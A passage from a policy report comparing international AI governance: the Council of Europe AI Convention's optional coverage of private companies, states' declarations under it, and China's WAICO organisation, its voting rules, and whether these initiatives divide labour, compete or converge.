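HUDERIA leaves the most difficult judgments to the team using it. It suggests that users consider combining the four ratings but prescribes no formula, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions about the same system. It is also voluntary, so a state can meet Article 16 without it, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the treaty. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025) records the launch of a HUDERIA Academy and a platform in June 2025 to put the method into practice. As of April 2026, the Council had not yet written the detailed materials on consulting stakeholders and dividing responsibilities.

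### The compromise on private firms

Private companies develop many of the AI systems that affect people's rights, so the treaty's effect depends heavily on how fully it covers them. Under Article 3, states must apply the whole Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as contractors and private providers of public services. The Convention therefore fully covers a company that runs a city's benefits software, but a looser rule applies if the company sells the same software to a bank for assessing loans.

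That rule obliges every state to "address risks and impacts" from private activities in line with the treaty's object and purpose. Each state must declare whether it will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22) to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time. Neither choice allows a state to limit its existing human rights obligations.

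Stoyanova finds it hard to tell the two options apart. Both leave the state to regulate companies through its own system, and the drafters accept administrative and even voluntary measures for addressing private risks. The declaration does affect what other governments can demand when the states that have joined report on their progress. If a state has promised to apply the Convention to companies, they can ask how it does so for each principle, from transparency to remedies. If it has promised other measures, it only has to show that those measures address the risks.

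The first draft applied to AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried them out. In July 2023 the negotiators removed that direct coverage. By December they were considering three options, one of which still covered both sectors. The other two placed a lighter duty on states with regard to private companies. Before the last plenary meeting in March 2024, negotiators added opt-out clauses for governments that wanted to exclude companies. The final version, which leaves the choice to each state, came from a drafting group that only potential parties could attend. Ævarsdóttir, who followed the negotiations for the Assembly, complained that it arrived too late for any meaningful discussion in the plenary.

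Several governments had wanted to restrict the treaty to public bodies. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* names the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and Japan, and describes an EU counterproposal without a default exemption for companies. (CADE calls all five observers, but the UK is a member of the Council of Europe.) These positions cannot be confirmed from the official record, because the committee's secretariat told Stoyanova in 2025 that the preparatory documents, including states' positions, were not public.

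### Criticism and the reply

Civil society groups attacked the plan before it was final. In ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), campaigners warned that states were about to give technology companies a "blank check". More than 90 organisations signed, according to AlgorithmWatch, which signed alongside Reporters Without Borders and the European Broadcasting Union. The signatories wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally, because private companies supply most of the systems that affect people and often use them too.

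Some of the criticism came from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data and had taken part in the talks as part of the EU delegation. In a statement before the final meeting, the EDPS (2024) warned that the draft could be a "missed opportunity". It objected that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict the negotiators' mandate, which called for an instrument that applied across sectors. It also expected states to apply the treaty differently because its provisions were so general, and it regretted the absence of "red lines". It cited the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, whose additional protocol bans human cloning, as a model.

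The final text only partly met the objection about scope, since every state must address private companies in some way but may choose not to apply the principles to them. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. CAIDP, a policy research centre, was disappointed that the text did not fully cover private-sector systems, which it considers to have the greatest impact.

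The reply is that a treaty for Europe alone would have missed much of the problem, because AI companies and their products cross borders, and that some of the governments in the talks would not accept equal coverage of the public and private sectors. Ævarsdóttir herself acknowledged that the treaty needed flexible wording so that states with different legal and political traditions could join. All five governments that CADE names later signed the Convention, which gives this reply some support.

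But the treaty could have been flexible in other ways. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted a clause that covered private companies by default and let a minority of states opt out under strict conditions. In a letter to the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, critics similarly argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. The critics' argument is stronger, though nobody can know whether the United States would have stayed in the talks on those terms.

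### The declarations so far

After the Council of Europe adopted the text, the Forum on Information and Democracy called on signatories to apply the Convention to the private sector, a choice each government would have to make (*The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI*, 2024). By October 2026, three of the 21 signatories had made a declaration, and Overheid.nl reproduces all three.

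On the day the Convention opened for signature, Norway declared in a single sentence that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, as the campaigners wanted. It did not name any law through which it would do so.

Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures". It repeated the treaty's wording without specifying the measures, which could range from a detailed statute to a voluntary code. Ævarsdóttir had expected every Council of Europe member that ratified the Convention to apply it in full to companies. Ukraine has signed but not ratified the Convention, and can still change its declaration.

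The EU declared in May 2026 that it would apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors by implementing the AI Act, and that other EU laws might contribute. The European Parliament had already consented to the Convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the Convention as a global baseline and the AI Act as a higher standard.

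That is true of the systems the Act regulates closely. But the Act places few duties on most AI systems, while the Convention's principles apply to any system that could interfere with rights. Two months after the declaration, the AI Omnibus weakened the EU's position further by postponing the high-risk duties. If the Convention enters into force before December 2027, the EU will have to rely mainly on its data protection and discrimination laws to protect someone whose bank uses AI to assess a loan application.

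None of the five governments that reportedly wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies has made a declaration. They do not have to choose until they ratify.

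## China's approach: an organization for cooperation and development

The EU and the Council of Europe start from the harm AI can do to people, while China's government starts from the countries that have little AI to regulate. It offers WAICO as the remedy for two problems. It argues that a few rich states began writing the rules while most of the world had no say, and that a country without computing power, data or trained staff can neither benefit from AI nor govern it.

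The phrase "international public good" recurs in this argument. China used it at the start of its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) printed on the day Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization. Economists call something a public good, as with street lighting, if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep people from using it. Most AI services meet neither condition, since companies charge for access and every query uses chips and electricity. A model with weights that anyone can download comes closer, which may be one reason Chinese officials mention open source so often.

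The phrase is mostly a political claim about who should have AI. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Li wanted countries to work together to develop AI "for the good of all". In the same speech, he warned that it could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

Good evidence supports the complaint about representation. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's Convention. It found that seven countries had taken part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), had taken part in none. The AI Act raises a similar problem, because a software firm in Nairobi must meet its conditions to sell in Madrid although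 Kenyans had no vote on them.

Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made the same complaint in November 2026, adding that governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology. China makes this complaint largely on behalf of other countries. China itself belongs to the G20, whose AI principles were on the UN body's list, and it signed the declaration of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

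Access to training and computing power also affects how well a country can govern AI. For example, a health ministry that wants to buy software for reading chest X-rays needs local images, people who can design a test, and machines to run it on to find out whether the software works on its own patients. Without them it has to accept the vendor's figures, however good its law on medical devices may be. Training and computing power are therefore part of governance as Beijing understands it. In June 2026, CGTN presented WAICO as governance through "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", a formula China has long used for the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad.

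However, a government that learns to run AI well may use it to watch its critics, and Beijing's argument mainly concerns relations between states. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which China (2025) submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, includes privacy, non-discrimination and human control. But it lists respect for national sovereignty near the top, and it expects suppliers to obey the laws of the countries where they sell. If a city wrongly refused a woman's housing claim because of a software recommendation, she would gain from WAICO only if her own government chose to use its new expertise to protect her.

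### What the WAICO agreement contains

China's legislature published its decision to ratify the agreement without attaching the text, and the foreign ministry's announcement of the signing only summarises it. Some outsiders have evidently seen the text, since Magliveras cites individual articles. The table lists the main provisions and who has described them.

| Subject | What is known | Known from |
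|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep its development "beneficial, safe and fair" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Principles | The purposes of the UN Charter; consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits; putting people first | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Legal form and seat | An independent intergovernmental organization in Shanghai | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
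| Functions | Harmonising technical standards, ensuring that systems work together, supporting open source | RCC |
| Organs and voting | A Council that decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of members present and voting | Magliveras, on Article 7 |
| Entry into force | After three ratifications | Magliveras, on Article 15 |
| Membership | The countries that signed on 16 July are founding members; the official summaries give no conditions for later entry | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
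| Funding | No details in the official summaries | |
| Withdrawal | No details in the official summaries | |

Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported that the agreement covers purpose, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, among other subjects. Xinhua did not mention funding or withdrawal, but the agreement may still cover them.

Of WAICO's functions, harmonising technical standards could affect companies most. If its members agreed on one test for X-ray software and wrote it into their purchasing rules, every manufacturer selling to those governments would have to pass it. The RCC's summary leaves open whether WAICO can adopt its own standards or only recommend those of other bodies, and whether members must follow them. If WAICO could require members to follow standards, it would be closer to a regulator than an advisory service, though it would still depend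 on each government to apply them.

Each WAICO member has one vote, however much it pays. If all 38 founding members were bound by its agreement and voting, a decision would need 26 votes, and China would need twelve allies to block it. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank in Beijing that China also initiated, votes depend largely on how much capital a country has subscribed. China holds about 26% of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions alone, because they need a three-quarters majority. On paper, then, China has given itself less power in WAICO than in the bank.

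The rule is less reassuring in the organization's first months. If the agreement entered into force with only three members, two votes could decide a matter when consensus failed. This makes Magliveras's worry about the low threshold more serious. If the Council is responsible for such decisions, early members might set the budget and staff rules and choose officials before most signatories had ratified.

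WAICO's funding could matter more than its voting rules. International organizations can rely on compulsory contributions, which members divide by a formula, or on voluntary gifts, which donors often reserve for particular projects. The World Health Organization gets most of its budget from voluntary gifts, so its large donors influence which diseases receive attention even though each member state has one vote. If WAICO ran mainly on Chinese gifts, China would have even more influence over its work than large donors have over the WHO's.

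A clear exit clause matters to a government that fears it may regret joining, because without one it might have to argue that it has a right to leave. If a treaty has no clause on withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

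### The action plans of 2025 and 2026

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is the fullest statement of what China wants international cooperation to cover. Its thirteen points are non-binding and include no deadlines or funding commitments.

On safety, China proposes that governments assess risks promptly, manage AI systems according to their type and level of risk, develop ways to test them, and share information about threats and emergencies. It also wants more research on making models interpretable, and ways to trace the origin of AI services. Much of this resembles the EU's approach, but the plan has no equivalent of the AI Act's list of high-risk uses or its bans, so each government would decide for itself which uses to regulate strictly.

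On standards, the plan relies on existing bodies, namely the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) and the two main international standards organizations, ISO and the IEC. Under the plan, they should speed up work on safety, industry and ethics, and take account of algorithmic bias. It is unclear what WAICO would add by harmonising standards as well. Many developing countries cannot afford to send engineers to dozens of committees, and WAICO could help them take part or apply the results. Members could also use it to agree on Chinese proposals before supporting them together in the older bodies. The official descriptions are consistent with both roles.

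The plan's open-source proposals include cross-border communities and platforms, shared basic resources, clearer licensing rules and open technical documentation. The stated aim is to lower the cost of innovation and avoid duplicated investment. For example, a university in Dhaka could adapt an existing model to Bengali medical records instead of paying to train a new one.

For capacity building, China lists cooperation on infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, high-quality datasets, and platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. Mutual recognition could save a small regulator a lot of work. If Malaysia has tested the X-ray software properly, Kenya may only need to check that it suits local patients and equipment. But Kenya would also inherit any mistakes in Malaysia's tests, so the arrangement depends on every participating laboratory being reliable.

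The July 2026 conference also produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development in AI and the other on its ethical governance, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The plans came from the conference, which was much larger than WAICO's membership. It drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), while 29 countries signed the agreement. The plans do not by themselves oblige WAICO's members to do anything.

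Xinhua's July account lists three areas of work for WAICO. The first, which has priority, is capacity building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, so that developing countries benefit equally from AI. Second, WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encourage a shared open-source ecosystem, and promote "AI+", Beijing's policy of building AI into industry, health care and public services. Third, it is to support the UN, including the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital cooperation.

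The matching service has a commercial side. The conference that followed the signing was also a trade fair, and China Daily reported that it drew 177 procurement delegations and intended purchases worth 20.36 billion yuan, about $3 billion. Chinese firms that sell models, cameras and cloud services could gain customers through WAICO. This is not improper, and the EU also defends its law partly as good for its own market. But it gives the host country an interest in which suppliers the organization recommends, so a conflict-of-interest rule would be useful.

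### What China has offered and what exists so far

Xi Jinping opened the conference on 17 July by calling WAICO's creation "an important milestone in the history of AI development", Xinhua reported. He also made several offers, of which commentators most often mention 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, though their accounts use different units. Caixin Global and *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), podcast notes from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, refer to training "slots". Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write of "training opportunities" in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

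The difference matters because one official might attend three courses, and a course might last a fortnight or a year. Even if every place on a course went to a different person, China would train a thousand people a year, or about 27 for each of the other 37 founding members. The number per country would be far lower if China spread the places across all developing countries. Twenty-seven well-chosen people could staff a small country's AI regulator, but they would make little difference to its industry.

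Caixin Global reports that China will also deploy "Mazu", an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries, and will set up centres for cooperation on AI applications with six regional and political groupings: ASEAN in Southeast Asia, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. China could do all this without WAICO, and Caixin Global's report does not make clear which of the projects, if any, the organization will run.

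Other leaders at the conference made requests that are harder to meet. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted developing countries to have wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, argued that governance should cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, and offered to host a regional office for Central Asia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for affordable computing and for mutually recognised governance standards covering model testing, risk identification and liability. Liability rules, which would decide who pays when AI causes harm, go well beyond WAICO's announced functions.

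China's capacity to supply computing power is uncertain. Graylin and colleagues report that practitioners in Shanghai put Huawei's AI chips roughly two generations behind the international leaders, and that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. Running a model takes much less hardware than training one, so China can more easily share models than the computing power needed to train them. A government that wanted to train its own national model would probably get less help from China than one that wanted to use an existing model in its clinics.

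China's government was stepping up preparations for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in June 2026, when it presented a white paper on global governance, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO now has a founding treaty, a host city and founding members. In November, Guo Jiakun said that it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, but Xinhua's report does not mention a head, budget or opening date.

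### Doubts about the design, and the reply

Much of the criticism of WAICO stems from how little outsiders can check. China proposed the organization, hosts it, was the first to ratify its treaty and has made the largest public offers so far, but the official summaries do not explain who will pay, who will appoint the staff or how far the organization's powers extend. Members formally have equal votes, but a small member cannot tell how much influence its vote will carry. For example, it may help outvote China on a work programme that nobody will then finance.

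Graylin and colleagues also describe a concern that WAICO gives China a way to spread its technical standards and make developing countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. For example, a ministry might send its engineers on a course that uses Chinese tools, buy the cloud service they know, and then adopt the standard that the service already meets. Each step would be reasonable, but after ten years changing supplier would be very expensive. American cloud companies create the same kind of dependence, but without an intergovernmental organization behind them.

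Open models weaken this objection. A government that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing, which it cannot do with a service on someone else's servers. Guterres praised China's open models for a similar reason, calling open source essential for accessibility. But their continued release depends on decisions that WAICO does not control. Graylin and colleagues note that Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said they felt no official pressure to stop releasing weights, and described openness as a business choice. If Beijing did restrict its best models, the claim that AI is a public good would be hard to defend, at least for the most capable systems.

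The word "safe" in WAICO's purpose is also ambiguous. People close to China's regulators told Graylin that safety there mainly means security and control of information, including whether AI output complies with the state's content rules. Laboratories gave little attention to the risk of losing control of advanced AI, though some safety institutions were taking it more seriously. Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, had a somewhat different impression of the top leadership. He recounts a leading AI safety researcher joking that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". A shared programme of safety tests would show which meaning prevails, because testing for politically sensitive answers has almost nothing in common with testing for help with biological weapons.

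WAICO's position outside the UN is also awkward for Beijing, which in its 2023 initiative supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. The organization it founded instead has no major Western democracy among its members. Chinese officials respond that WAICO will follow the UN Charter, help carry out the Global Digital Compact and explore cooperation with the UN. China may also have had practical reasons for working outside the UN. It could open a treaty for signature within a year of proposing it, whereas a new UN body would have needed governments that oppose the idea to agree to it or at least tolerate it.

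The main official reply to the charge of dominance is that WAICO constrains nobody. Xinhua's July account describes it as a platform for exchange and cooperation among sovereign equals. According to the account, joining does not affect members' cooperation with third parties, and the organization will not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. These assurances should reassure a government that wants Chinese training and wants to sell software in Europe. However, the account includes little about money or appointments, and somebody will have to decide which constraints are necessary.

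The reassurance also limits what WAICO can do about AI itself. If membership leaves governments as free as before, citizens of a member state get no new protection against their government, and neighbouring countries get no new assurance about dangerous systems developed there. Beijing can reasonably answer that it never promised either, and that countries without AI specialists need the specialists first. Its case is strongest on that need, and weaker when its officials present WAICO as a milestone in global governance.

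Chinese scholars put more weight on representation. The Tsinghua podcast, which Xiao Qian hosted with guests from Fudan University and the University of Hong Kong, discussed whether Americans see WAICO as a geopolitical instrument or a multilateral public good. Its introduction credits the organization with strengthening the Global South's voice. The voting rule supports this claim, because Togo's vote in WAICO's Council would count as much as China's. Togo had no vote on the AI Act, and non-European countries that missed the Convention's negotiations could consider joining only after the text was complete. How much influence a Council vote gives will depend on whether members other than China can put projects on the agenda and get them funded. Graylin was watching for the first work programme as an early sign of this.

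## Division of labour, rivalry or convergence: three readings

Chinese officials present WAICO as a body that constrains nobody, and if they are right, it need not be a problem for the EU or the Council of Europe. Some analysts think the three initiatives do different jobs (market rules, human rights and development aid) and can coexist. Others think they are competing to win over the same governments and shape the same norms. Some researchers think the diplomacy matters less than it seems, because laws, tests and technical standards are becoming more alike.

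### Overlapping bodies with nobody in charge

No legal hierarchy ranks the AI Act, the Convention and WAICO, except inside the EU, whose courts place its international agreements above its ordinary regulations. Scholars of international relations call this a regime complex: several overlapping institutions govern the same broad issue, and none has authority over the rest. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 to describe the rules on plant genetic resources, which fell partly under a trade agreement on patents, a biodiversity treaty and the UN's food agency.

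Tallberg, Erman and colleagues concluded in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI governance was already a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. They expected legal inconsistencies because the main powers want different things. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also predicted a regime complex. OpenAI's founders had instead proposed a single body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

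A regime complex allows forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body suits it best. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) distinguishes four kinds: moving to another venue, abandoning an organization, creating a new one, and working in several so that they compete. Success usually depends on power, and the United States led most of the successful cases, but weaker states can try it too. On this classification, China created a new venue when it founded WAICO, and a small state that accepts training from Shanghai while it negotiates in Strasbourg is working in several venues.

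Governments can choose among the Convention, WAICO and the UN's new forums, but they cannot opt out of the AI Act's reach over foreign firms. Washington has also begun to object to some combinations. A Reuters story of August 2026, published in The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, described a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Kazakhstan had caused the alarm by joining both WAICO and Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) noted that the letter had not yet been sent and named neither China nor WAICO.

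Scholars disagree about whether to reduce the fragmentation. Cihon and colleagues see benefits in letting forums compete and adapt, but warn that forum shopping can delay or weaken urgent rules, and they leave open which effect is larger. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) would strengthen the existing weak regime complex because they consider anything more ambitious unrealistic, given competition between states and badly functioning institutions. Others want a central body. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog proposed giving WAICO authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. The official summaries of the agreement signed in July mention no monitoring, so for now WAICO is one more body in the regime complex.

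### Different jobs

On the first reading, the initiatives divide the labour because each leaves work for the others to do. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen international AI instruments from 0 to 2 on how strongly they emphasise closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The AI Act and the Convention both scored 0, while WAICO scored 2, though they judged it from its proposed design before the signing. The Council of Europe does not offer computing power, so a government that needs it can hardly choose the Convention over WAICO.

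European institutions have gone furthest in explaining how their own texts fit together. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the member governments decided that the EU will implement the Convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law, and found that the two "coincide to a large extent". The treaty states principles that the regulation carries out. *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026), a policy brief by Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, places HUDERIA between them as a guide to assessing risk, and recommends the three tiers as a model for other countries. European Interest described the Convention as putting existing EU policy into an international framework. The Council of Europe (2026) welcomed the European Parliament's vote as institutional support for its treaty.

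Only the EU may conclude a treaty that could affect its common rules, so the finding that the two texts coincide also strengthened the legal case for the EU to join the convention without its member states. The governments drew that conclusion in the same paragraph.

The most prominent support for WAICO comes from the UN Secretary-General. In his Shanghai speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, Guterres (2026) called the organization a "natural development" of Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative and asked for governance that is "inclusive, networked, and anchored in international law". A network has room for a Chinese organization, but the phrase "natural development" ties WAICO to an earlier Chinese plan rather than to the UN's own work. He also said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had already built the table.

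The Dialogue had first met in Geneva ten days earlier. In the EU's statement there, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a senior Commission official offered the EU's risk-based rules as experience to share and did not mention WAICO. The European statements therefore explain how the AI Act and the Convention fit together, but WAICO's place beside them is an inference from what it offers.

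Research on other bodies makes the inference riskier. Guey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Johannes Geith and two co-authors coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found that their functions differed only weakly. Geith's *The AI governance regime complex* (2026) still describes the arrangements as nascent and partially overlapping. If other bodies have taken on one another's work, WAICO may do so too.

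### Competition for the same governments and norms

An organization can compete with the EU without copying it. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes this argument in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Bratislava. Institutions convene governments, train officials and set standards, which over time shapes what everyone accepts as good practice. China would not need WAICO to replace any existing forum, because members that had accepted Beijing's approach could promote it elsewhere. Caster sees direct competition with the EU for "the same diplomatic and normative influence", and calls the signature of Serbia, a European state, a wake-up call.

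Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expects Beijing to use WAICO in much this way, building a preliminary consensus there and then coordinating positions at the UN. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) explains why governments might go along. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked near the best American ones and cost much less to run. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would make little headway without models like this. It describes a Chinese strategy of courting countries in the Global South and setting international norms with their help.

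Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that as Beijing's regulatory standards spread, Chinese companies will export their models more easily and American firms will face higher costs. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, also thinks Beijing is promoting a non-Western order, but acknowledges that little is known about WAICO.

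Chinese commentators also describe a contest, though mainly with Washington. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a comparison by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which sees "two divergent paths", a multilateral, open-source one anchored in WAICO and an American one of export controls, exclusive groups and technology blocs. The EU appears only as America's partner in a trade and technology council. The institute lists six fields where cooperation remains feasible, including civilian technical standards and risks from models that could help someone make biological weapons. It also credits WAICO with coordinating rules on how to classify the risks of large models. The official summaries do not mention this function, which would overlap with the work of the EU's AI Office.

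Guey and colleagues tried to measure how far the three instruments are opposed. They scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1 on a set of principles, added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for rights and safety. The AI Act scored −2, the lowest possible, the Convention −1.5 and WAICO +2. They class WAICO as competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the terms of existing ones, though they think it looks more like a caucus for the Global South than a rival rule-book.

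The subtraction treats development and rights as opposites, which believers in a division of labour deny, so part of the answer is built into the index. A body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, the same as one that gave full weight to development alone.

Basu gives the best reason to doubt that Beijing will win such a contest. Developing countries use Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars without endorsing the political vision behind them, and many also value human rights safeguards. Alvin Graylin, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, judges that the competitive reading is right about China's intent and the complementary reading is right about substance, since WAICO's agenda closely matches an AI fund that the UN Secretary-General has proposed.

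### Practice growing alike

Researchers who compare laws and strategies often see smaller differences between countries than diplomats do. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes "three converging approaches" to governance: regulating AI by the setting in which people use it, intervening earlier in its development, and relying on scientific evidence. Yao blames competition between great powers for much of the remaining fragmentation.

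*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also finds convergence, with many governments taking up the idea of governing models by their capabilities, as the AI Act does for general-purpose models. Yao, by contrast, describes a shift away from models and towards uses. Little of the convergence in the twenty jurisdictions is binding, and half of them have no binding provision on general-purpose models.

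Agreement on principles is common, but it is weak evidence of convergence. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) finds that 68 of 74 national strategies endorse the ethical use of AI, but that countries diverge on regulation and on how to involve citizens. Governments can also use the same term with different aims. The Next Web observes that Europe uses "digital sovereignty" mostly to mean control over its own infrastructure and data, while Beijing's use of the term includes a right to be left alone by other governments.

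Technical standards offer a better argument for convergence, because a company would rather build and test a product once than three times. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) explains that, because the AI Act gives European standards legal weight, parts of one assessment could count in the EU, the United States and China if European and international standards bodies adopted the same specifications. But geopolitical tension is currently reducing collaboration between those bodies. CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European standards organizations, reported a small step towards collaboration in July, when Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs their AI committee, spoke at a standards forum during the Shanghai conference.

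Countries might also cooperate without harmonising their laws. Graylin was impressed by a proposal at the same conference for "governance interfaces", under which governments would keep their own rules but share test suites and a common vocabulary for reporting incidents. Its model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed as adversaries.

If practice converges, rules may become weaker everywhere. Yao notes that Britain and the United States have renamed their AI safety institutes and that recent summits have turned from safety towards investment. The EU's own representative promoted an "AI-first approach" in Geneva.

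### WAICO as a supplier

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS writing in the same collection as Caster, thinks that treating WAICO as a place for making norms, as much of this debate does, "might be the wrong starting point". On present evidence, WAICO looks to her like a container for work that China already does bilaterally, mostly in the Global South. Graylin likewise calls it an "infrastructure-and-capacity initiative". Blablová thinks norms may still spread, but through infrastructure and models rather than documents. For instance, a ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model adopts the model's safety settings and content limits without a vote on them.

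Basu sees movement in the opposite direction. For years China sought influence by exporting networks and facial recognition systems, and it is now also campaigning to change global norms and institutions. The two views are compatible, because Basu describes Beijing's ambitions and Blablová describes what WAICO has to work with so far.

Supplying infrastructure does not rule out rivalry either. In *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin regards China's package of models, training, standards and infrastructure as a more consequential successor to the debts that countries took on under the Belt and Road Initiative. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also wrote for CEIAS, doubts that Chinese companies can afford this role for long, because developers who give away their model weights cannot charge much for their models.

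### Four questions that divide the readings

If governments join both WAICO and the Convention and stay in both, that would support the division-of-labour reading. Separate memberships would fit the rivalry reading, and Guey and colleagues predict that WAICO will draw mainly on developing countries missing from the Western-led bodies. But rich countries have little reason to join WAICO for training places, so separate memberships could also mean that each state joined what it needed. It would be much clearer evidence of rivalry if a government wanted both and gave one up under pressure. If convergence is the better account, membership should make little difference to the laws a country passes.

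The three readings also differ over what each initiative can enforce. Fines for companies in the EU, reports by states under the Convention and no coercive powers for WAICO would fit a division of labour. The case for rivalry would be stronger if WAICO could bind its members to technical standards or made its help conditional on adopting them. Weak enforcement everywhere would leave more to voluntary practice, and would support convergence only if companies adopted similar safeguards without being compelled.

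Conflicts between duties are easiest to see from a company's side. Suppose a firm sells X-ray software in Spain and in Senegal, a founding member of WAICO. If EU law and WAICO standards made it impossible to follow one country's rules without breaking the other's, that would be strong evidence of rivalry. Rules that dealt with different matters, such as safety in Spain and staff training in Senegal, would point to a division of labour. One set of test results that satisfied both regulators would favour convergence.

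The last question is whether countries' practices are becoming more alike. The answer depends more on what developers must do before releasing a system than on the principles governments endorse. Common tests and incident reports across countries in different initiatives would support convergence. Two blocs, each with uniform standards incompatible with the other's, would support rivalry. Lasting differences that did not obstruct trade or cooperation would fit a division of labour.

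## Who has joined which, and who has stayed out

A country cannot join the AI Act separately. The Act applies in the 27 EU member states and can reach Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway through the European Economic Area, which extends most single-market law to those three once they and the EU agree to add it. The Convention and WAICO have their own participants, and both gained more during 2026.

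### The Convention's 21 signatories

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch treaty database, Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU) to the Council of Europe AI convention. Only the EU had ratified it. Ten signed on the opening day in September 2024, six more by mid-May 2025, and five over the next thirteen months. Albania was the most recent, on 15 June 2026, when the Council of Europe also gave the total as 21.

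Most of the world's governments could not have signed the Convention, because Article 30 opens it only to the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU, and the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations. Once the treaty is in force, the Council of Europe's governments can invite other countries to join, but only if every party agrees.

| Group | Signed by 23 October 2026 | Could sign but had not |
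|---|---|---|
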